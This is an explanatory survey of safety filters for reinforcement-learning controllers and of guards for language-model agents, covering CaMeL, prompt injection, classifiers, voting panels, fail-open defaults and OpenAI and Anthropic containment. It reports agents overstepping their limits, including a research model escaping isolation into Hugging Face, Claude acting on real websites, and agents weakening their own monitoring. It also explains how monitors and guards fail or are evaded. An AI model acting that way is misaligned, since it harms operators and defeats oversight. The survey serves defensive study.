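Another obstacle is that most shields assume designers know how the world responds to each action. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption by letting designers give ranges of probabilities. For the delivery robot, a step might use two units of charge with a probability between 5% and 20%, and the shield would use the worst value in that range. They prove that their shield permits every controller that is safe in this worst case, and no others. "Safe" here means that the controller follows the rule with at least a chosen probability, so some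 risk remains.

Designers can also estimate the shield from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one set of data to enlarge the region that the shield permits and a separate set to certify that region. Using the same data for both could make the region look safer than it is.

### Does a safety filter hold the controller back?

In theory, a perfect safety filter does not reduce the performance a controller can eventually reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a filter that blocks every action that could lead to unavoidable failure and leaves all others unchanged. The best safe way to do the task never involves a blocked action, so a controller can still learn it with the filter on. The result requires the same filter to stay on after training.

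They tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle a point without hitting anything. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. The car never broke the safety rules in five training runs for each task, and by the end it performed as well as or better than cars trained by conventional methods. The predictions presumably came from the same simulator as the test, so they had none of the model errors that affected Jäger's real robot.

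Another filter used a neural network to judge whether each action was safe. It allowed some violations, although fewer than the conventional methods.

A safety filter can work poorly if it is added only after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots trained with the filter in place won 76.5% of their games, while robots trained by four other methods won between 37% and 56%. Giving those other robots the same filter after training made them break the rules less often, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points.

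In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut the best conventional method's win rate from 68% to 46% and barely changed how often it broke the rules. The controller had not learned to work with the corrections and kept proposing actions that the filter had to change.

### Does the controller learn to lean on it?

A controller trained with a filter may learn to rely on it. Near the wall, the filter changes requests for 5, 6 and 60 metres per second to 4. The robot's motion and reward are the same each time, so training doesn't teach the controller that 60 is a worse request than 5. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect action aliasing.

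A common remedy is to penalize the controller in proportion to the correction. The three requests would then receive penalties of 1, 2 and 56 points, so the controller learns to request a speed that needs no correction. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often gave better results than fixed ones or none.

Two groups directly measured how much controllers relied on their protection by testing them with it on and then off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation. Yang and colleagues simulated a robot finding its way around obstacles and tested each controller in 1,000 random layouts.

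| Task | Penalty for corrections in training? | Success with protection on | Success with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles (Yang) | No | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Obstacles (Yang) | Yes | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Pendulum (Hamilton) | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum (Hamilton) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D (Hamilton) | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D (Hamilton) | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D (Hamilton) | No | 50% | 44% |
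| Docking in 3D (Hamilton) | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Reliance on the filter is therefore common but not inevitable. In the obstacle task, a controller trained with neither filter nor penalty succeeded in 51.4% of layouts. The controller that had always had a filter in training did worse than this when the filter was removed. The penalty nearly eliminated reliance in this task and in 3D docking, but only reduced it in 2D docking. With the same settings, results still varied with the random numbers used in training.

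The docking and pendulum figures come from a Simplex design, not one that makes the smallest possible change to each action. Hamilton and colleagues found that switching at the last moment was generally better for training, because the training data then included more of the consequences of the controller's own actions.

A falling number of corrections doesn't prove that a controller can manage alone. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily at the start of training and much less later, but the car may still need the few corrections that remain. To find out, engineers have to switch the filter off in a simulator.

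Yang and colleagues ran a humanoid robot without a filter after training, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. They argue that errors in a real robot's position estimate make a filter hard to use at run time. But in their simulation, removing the filter raised the failure rate of even the penalised controller from 1.0% to 7.3%, so there is a good case for keeping it wherever the estimates are reliable enough.

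The penalty is worth using even if the filter stays on. If the filter fails in one situation out of 1,000, independently of the controller, then at the failure rates from the obstacle task, both would fail together about 6 times in 10,000 without the penalty and 0.7 times with it. The real benefit may be smaller because the filter and the controller often use the same perception.

### Can the rule itself be learned?

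Writing h for a robot and a wall is easy. But the robots in the game by Wu and colleagues have 12 leg joints, and their controllers receive 62 numbers at each step. Nobody can easily write down which combinations lead to a fall, so the researchers trained a neural network to judge this, using a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. Even with this filter, the robots broke a safety rule in 10% of their games. Against a human opponent, they did so in 3 of 20 rounds.

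*FAITH* (2026) also learns its safety filter, from stored experience that includes earlier unsafe moments. Such filters can prevent many accidents, but they are themselves learned controllers and can make confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

Engineers can get more assurance by checking the learned rule. A neural network used as a barrier function certifies that the machine is safe if the network meets certain mathematical conditions. Training doesn't ensure that it meets them everywhere. A separate program can check this, but the work grows very quickly with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 points for each of six quantities, the program would have to examine a trillion combinations, whereas a single path through them might need only about 100 points.

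Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check the certificate while the machine is running, and only in the region it could soon reach. Their monitor works as follows:

1. It calculates all the states that the machine could reach within a set time, whatever the controller does within its known limits.
2. If none of these states is unsafe, the machine continues.
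3. Otherwise, the monitor finds the nearby part of the boundary where the certificate is zero and checks the conditions there.
4. If a condition fails, the monitor gives a warning, which can trigger a backup controller.

Step 3 is fast because each unit in the network outputs either zero or a weighted sum. Within a small region, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a computer can check exactly.

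The experiment simulated one satellite approaching another from 323 random starting states, with a new control action every 0.1 seconds. The table compares checking all states in advance with checking the next 20 seconds at run time.

| Size of the certificate network | Check in advance | Average time per step at run time | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | Valid, after 50 seconds | 4 ms | None |
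| 4 layers of 8 units | Valid, after 253 seconds | 8 ms | None |
| 8 layers of 16 units | No answer after 2 hours | 4 to 8 ms | About half |
| 16 layers of 16 units | Invalid, after 6 seconds | 4 to 9 ms | 56% |

The run-time check found faults in the network that the other method couldn't settle in two hours, but its results depend heavily on how far ahead it checks. For the largest network, it gave a warning in 5 of the 323 runs when checking 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when checking 20 seconds ahead. Some warnings may be needless, because a warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, not that the satellite was about to crash.

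The mathematical guarantee requires every check to finish before the next observation. Average check times are well below 100 milliseconds, but an occasional check could still be slow, and Henzinger and colleagues say that many checks may be necessary near the boundary. They also warn that a backup controller may not have time to act if the machine is already close to leaving the safe region. They report results on warnings and computing time, but not on whether a backup controller kept the machine in the safe region.

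Whether this still counts as a safety layer that isn't learned depends on which part has to be right. If somebody states that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, whether the answer came from a calculation or a guess. Similarly, a poor learned certificate endangers nobody as long as the checker catches the fault in time and a backup can act. The protection then comes from the checker, which people wrote and can inspect. Without such a check, it depends on the network's training.

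The checker relies on a model of how the machine moves, a correct list of unsafe states and an accurate estimate of the present state. If the estimated distance to a wall is 8 metres but the true distance is 5, the checker may approve an action that leads to a collision.

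## What can stand between a language-model agent and its tools?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, like those behind chatbots, reads text and decides which software tools to use. A tool might search a mailbox, run a command on a server or pay an invoice. The model only writes a structured request, such as "send email" with an address and a message. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. Every action has to pass through that program, so it is a natural place for a safety layer.

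A safety filter for a robot near a wall can define harm as a distance below 1 metre. A number like this can rarely define the harm from a language-model agent's actions. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free up space on a database server. It finds a backup folder named "active", takes the name to mean that backups are still in progress, and deletes the contents. The command is valid and the agent has permission to delete files. The same command would have been routine in another folder, but this one held the only copies that could be used to restore the database.

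Whether the deletion does harm depends on facts that don't appear in the command, such as which other backups exist. A shield works from a list of states and actions, and nobody can write such a list for a whole company's computers.

Actions that are acceptable separately can also be harmful together. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, give the example of a telecoms network where one controller uses more resources to speed up traffic while another cuts resources to save energy. They add that predicting an action's effects in a simulation doesn't settle whether to allow it.

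Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a problem robots mostly don't have. The model receives both the user's instructions and the contents of emails, web pages and files as text. If an email contains an instruction to the agent, the model may follow it as though the user had written it.

### Restrictions that need no judgement

Some protections hold whatever the agent writes, because another program refuses the request without considering its purpose.

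| Restriction | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No network connection | Contact with outside systems | Deleting files on the agent's own machine |
| Read-only credentials | Changing or deleting records | Reading private records and passing them on |
| Spending cap | Losses above the cap | Foolish purchases below it |
| List of allowed actions | Everything not on the list | A listed action with harmful contents, such as an email to the wrong person |

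Unlike physical limits, these restrictions depend on working software. A spending cap, for example, needs a counter that the agent can't reset. Both kinds work only if the task doesn't require what they block. Read-only credentials are enough for an agent that summarises sales figures, but not for one that deletes old backups.

Designers can sometimes change the tool to meet that condition. If the only deletion tool moves files to a bin for 30 days, a wrong deletion does little harm if somebody notices it within that time.

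He and Yu's system has the agent fill in a form instead of writing free-form commands. The agent names the resource, the operation and conditions that must still be true afterwards. Fixed conditions reliably enforce exactly what they state, but people can easily state the wrong thing. For example, one of the paper's sample conditions requires at least one backup volume to exist. This would not protect against the deletion described earlier, because the condition counts volumes, not usable backups, and would still be true after the agent had emptied the only useful one.

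Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent becomes easy to exploit when it can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents a stranger's text from making the agent leak the data, but an assistant that answers email needs all three.

### How does CaMeL track where data came from?

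*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design for agents that have to read text from strangers and also act for their users. CaMeL lets the agent handle untrusted text but uses ordinary code to control what that text can affect.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL proceeds as follows:

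1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program has to extract something from text, a "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns the address. This model has no tools.
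4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy. If the policy forbids the call, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

The labels follow the data through every calculation. Let S(x) be the sources of a value x and R(x) the people who may read it. If the program combines a and b into a new value c, then in effect

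S(c) = S(a) ∪ S(b) and R(c) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

When two values are combined, the new value keeps the sources of both, and only people who may read both may read it. If Ann and Bob may read a report but only Ann may read a salary list, only Ann may read an email that includes both.

Suppose a stranger has edited the notes and replaced Bob's address with their own. The quarantined model returns the wrong address, and CaMeL doesn't detect the error. But the address has a label showing that it came from the notes, and the stranger isn't among the people who may read the document. If the policy allows a document to go only to its permitted readers or to an address that the user typed, the interpreter stops the email.

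Untrusted text also can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw that text. The text can still supply a false value or affect which branch runs. These guarantees depend on a correct interpreter, correct labels and a policy that forbids the right things, but not on either model recognising an attack.

#### What the protection costs

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test the design, contains 97 tasks for an assistant that handles email, bank payments, travel bookings and the like, and 629 tests in which somebody tries to hijack it. With CaMeL the agent completed 77% of the tasks (67% in an earlier version of the paper), compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the pieces of words that language models process, so each task costs more and probably takes longer.

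An average loss of 7 percentage points is small in return for a guarantee of this kind, but the design handles one type of task badly. If a user writes "do whatever is on the to-do list in my inbox", the privileged model can't plan the steps, because it isn't allowed to read the list. An agent that had to decide its next move from each web page it opened would constantly have the same problem.

Users or their employers also have to write the policies. A policy that asks the user to approve every second action will tire users and train them to click "yes", which weakens the protection. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say that CaMeL doesn't prevent attacks that only change text, such as a stranger's email that makes the agent give the user a misleading summary. It also doesn't fully prevent leaks through indirect signs, such as how long a program takes to run.

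CaMeL might not have saved the database either. The agent misread a folder name, and no untrusted data flowed anywhere it shouldn't have. The deletion would have gone ahead unless somebody had written a policy about that folder.

#### Later work

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) criticises CaMeL for trusting whatever the user types. People often paste in text they haven't read closely, so the paper proposes screening the user's request and checking the agent's output for leaks and manipulation.

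*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a more flexible approach. The planner chooses its steps one at a time, as an ordinary agent does, while the surrounding code tracks labels on the data and hides untrusted text from the planner where possible. The agent can therefore react to what it finds, but once the planner has read untrusted text, the code has to restrict what the planner does next.

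*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the original idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A planner writes out every possible branch of the plan in advance. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The loss is much larger than on AgentDojo, which makes sense because an agent using a screen has to react more to what appears. The paper also reports that a misleading screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a valid plan.

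### What do learned guards read, and how often are they wrong?

A safety classifier is a model trained to recognise dangerous requests or actions. It can judge things that labels and permissions don't capture, such as whether a question about chemistry is leading towards building a weapon. But it makes errors, so it resembles the switching layer of an auto-darkening welding filter, which can fail to darken when an arc starts.

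Some classifiers screen the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a pair, one on users' messages to an Anthropic model and the other on its answers. The pair reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

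*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cut that computing overhead to about 1%. A very simple classifier reads the model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway, and a larger classifier checks only the exchanges that seem suspicious. The newer system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These figures are impressive, but they describe conversations about a narrow range of dangerous subjects, and a request for instructions to make a nerve agent is easier to recognise than a tool call that deletes the wrong folder.

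Error rates for judging an agent's actions are higher. In 2026 Anthropic added an automatic mode to Claude Code, its programming agent, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead without the user's approval. Users had been approving 93% of permission requests, which suggests many had stopped reading them. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

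With only 52 cases, the true rate for the last group could be from about 9% to 30%. Even the lower figure matters, because an agent often tries another way after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three got through would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Claude Code therefore stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, a simple count that works however poor the classifier's judgement is.

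#### Guards that act after the event

A classifier can also monitor an agent without delaying each action. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI uses classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators review the model's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for problems such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

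Monitoring an agent's full sequence of actions helps catch actions that look harmless separately, but it takes time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in time. An alert after 30 minutes can stop an agent that is slowly gaining access it shouldn't have, but it can't undo the deletion of a database.

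OpenAI tested such monitoring by replaying a small set of tasks in which a model had previously misbehaved, with a new monitor in place. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not report a detection rate, and the developers already knew about this kind of misbehaviour when they tested the monitor.

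### Why a guard can fail together with the agent

A language model used as a guard was trained on much of the same text as the agent and may misunderstand the same things. If an agent takes "active" to mean unfinished, a guard built on the same model may interpret it the same way. Text from a stranger that misleads the agent may also mislead the guard, because the guard has to read the text to judge it.

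Adding guards helps most if their errors are unrelated, as with the arc sensors on a welding filter. If any guard can block an action, three guards that each approve 18.5% of unsafe actions would together approve 0.6% with independent errors, but 18.5% if they always made the same errors.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test than accidents. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks, including several learned filters. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but more than 90% of the adapted attacks succeeded against most of them. A low miss rate on fixed examples is therefore weak evidence that a guard will stop an attacker who can study it and keep trying.

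Designers can reduce the overlap by limiting what the guard reads. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or tool results, which might contain a stranger's instructions. It may therefore lack a fact it needs, such as what the folder contained. CaMeL's interpreter avoids the overlap more completely because it compares labels without interpreting the text.

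### Putting a change to the vote

He and Yu proposed another way to reduce shared errors in June 2026. In their system, several different models vote on each change that an agent wants to make to a company's computers:

1. The agent submits the change with a record of the evidence behind it.
2. Ordinary code estimates how much damage the change could do and selects two, four or seven voters. The voters use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.
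3. Each voter works in an isolated container with no network connection and no power to change anything. It returns a signed vote.
4. Ordinary code adds up the approvals, and voters in critical roles can veto.
5. A separate gate checks the signatures and makes the change only if the vote passed.

The damage estimate uses the worst of several scores instead of their average, so an irreversible deletion counts as risky even if the data isn't sensitive. A change passes if

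Σ wᵢ × cᵢ ≥ τ

where the sum covers the voters who approve, wᵢ is a voter's weight, cᵢ is a confidence score based partly on how reliable the voter has been in the past, and τ is a threshold that rises with the risk. Suppose three voters have weights of 1, 1 and 0.8 and confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the threshold is 2. If all approve, the total is 2.1 and the change passes. If the third rejects it, the total is 1.7 and the change fails.

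He and Yu tested this on invented changes to cloud systems, 250 safe and 120 unsafe, and ran each of them five times:

| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several voters using the same model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Voters with different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The varied panel approved about 2 of 600 unsafe proposals. It added a median delay of 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for the riskiest. Such delays would be far too long for routing network traffic but hardly matter for a change to a database. The panel cost between half a cent and 8 cents per change.

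Some of the difference between the voters sharing a model and the agent that checked itself may come from the voters' weaker judgement, because they all used a small, fast model while the agent used the same model that had written the proposal. The result is therefore limited evidence that adding voters alone doesn't help. There is better evidence that shared errors are dangerous. When He and Yu simulated increasingly similar errors in the varied panel, the share of unsafe changes it approved rose from 0.1% to 8.4%.

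The test is also easier than real use. He and Yu generated the changes from templates and labelled them themselves, and none of the unsafe ones was designed to deceive the voters. They also wrote the fixed rules, and a company that knew its own systems could probably write better ones. The 0.3% result shows that varied voters can catch mistakes that simple rules miss, but a determined attacker might get through more often.

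### What happens when the check doesn't answer?

Any check can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The waiting program then has to either let the action through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Someone has to choose this default in advance, and an unsuitable one can undo the benefit of a good check.

Suppose a panel approves 0.3% of unsafe changes, and 1% of votes time out. If the system fails open, it approves 1% + 99% × 0.3%, or about 1.3%, of unsafe changes, more than four times the original rate. If it fails closed, it approves slightly under 0.3%, but the share of safe changes it rejects rises from 3.1% to about 4.1%. Failing open also means that anything that delays the check past its time limit disables it.

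Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, can send a proposed change to a separate service, called an admission webhook, for review before accepting it. A setting named failurePolicy determines what happens if the service gives no usable answer. "Fail" rejects the change, and "Ignore" lets it continue as if the service had not objected. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the current default is "Fail", with a 10-second timeout. In an earlier version of the interface, it was "Ignore".

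Gatekeeper, a popular add-on that checks changes against written rules, sets its failure policy to "Ignore" by default because, according to its documentation, its developers can't know how reliably it will run on each customer's computers. If a check that fails closed goes down, it can block every change, possibly including the one that would repair it. Gatekeeper also inspects the system periodically and reports violations that got through. This is reasonable for a missing label, which someone can add the next day, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion.

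He and Yu's prototype uses an admission webhook as its gate. Voting happens beforehand, so the webhook only has to verify signatures, which is quick. It blocks the change if the signatures are missing or the vote failed. If the system can't assemble a varied enough panel, it rejects the change or refers it to a person. He and Yu recommend a separate emergency route for people, with strong identity checks and a record of every use.

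Agent products, and sometimes parts of the same product, differ in whether they block an action when a check fails to run properly. Claude Code lets users add their own checking program, called a hook, that runs before each tool call. According to its documentation, the hook blocks the call if it returns exit code 2 when it finishes. Most other error codes let the call go ahead, including 1, the usual code for a failure. A hook written to enforce a rule can therefore fail open if it crashes. By contrast, OpenAI's system for stopping its own research models stops their output if the system itself goes down.

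The better default depends on the action. If an agent can't get approval, it could reasonably go ahead and read a public web page, but it should wait before deleting a database. Designers can set a separate default for each kind of action, so that a broken check delays only the changes that would be hard to undo.

### Containment at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company combines fixed restrictions with learned guards. OpenAI published it after an incident in July, when one of its research models got past the company's isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The fullest account in Japanese is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

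OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, October 2026). It isolates them with a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the model's work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. OpenAI keeps testing these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get through them. It relies on isolation at this stage because it judges that nobody can yet count on a model's training alone to prevent harm.

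Cutting off live internet access is practical during training, which can do without it. Once employees start using a model for everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, because it needs them to be useful. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more at this stage on the model's own good behaviour, classifiers and monitoring.

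#### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output and stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The stop takes effect in the system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on researchers adding a stop function to their own programs. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay occurs because the system running the models stores its permission to run a model for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

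A large group of agents can make many tool calls in 35 seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each made one tool call every 10 seconds, they would make 35,000 calls before the stop took effect.

The decision to stop can take much longer than the stop itself. On 20 September 2026, a research model gained limited internet access during training. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the job. A 35-second stop would have made little difference without a faster decision. OpenAI has since automated part of that decision, so a job now stops when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added further blocks in two independent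 layers.

#### Anthropic's internal tests

Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models took actions they should not have taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

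| Measure | Where it applies | What it can prevent | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offline training | Training of its most advanced models | Contact with outside systems | Damage inside the research network, and later use by staff |
| OpenAI's Control Room | All research jobs that run a model | Further output after a decision to stop | Anything the model does before the stop takes effect |
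| Anthropic's suspension | Internal evaluations | Unintended actions on real websites during tests | Employees' and customers' use of Claude |

Anthropic's cases came from both evaluations and internal use, so the suspension covers only some of the situations that led to it. Tests without internet access are safer but probably less informative, because an agent that will later work on the live web may behave differently on a copy of it.

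### Keeping the layer out of the agent's reach

Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so a safety layer should lie outside the agent's permissions. A robot arm can't alter the steel block that stops it, but an agent that manages computers may be managing the ones that run its safety layer.

The agent should have its own account, with no right to alter the guard's rules, time limits or records. On Kubernetes, this includes the failurePolicy setting. The service that checks actions should run on machines that the agent can't administer, and a person should have to approve any change to it, even when the agent has a plausible reason for asking.

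The same applies to services that the agent shares with others. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that an account holds even when it doesn't need them. OpenAI is also separating its networks so that someone who compromises one job doesn't automatically gain wider access.
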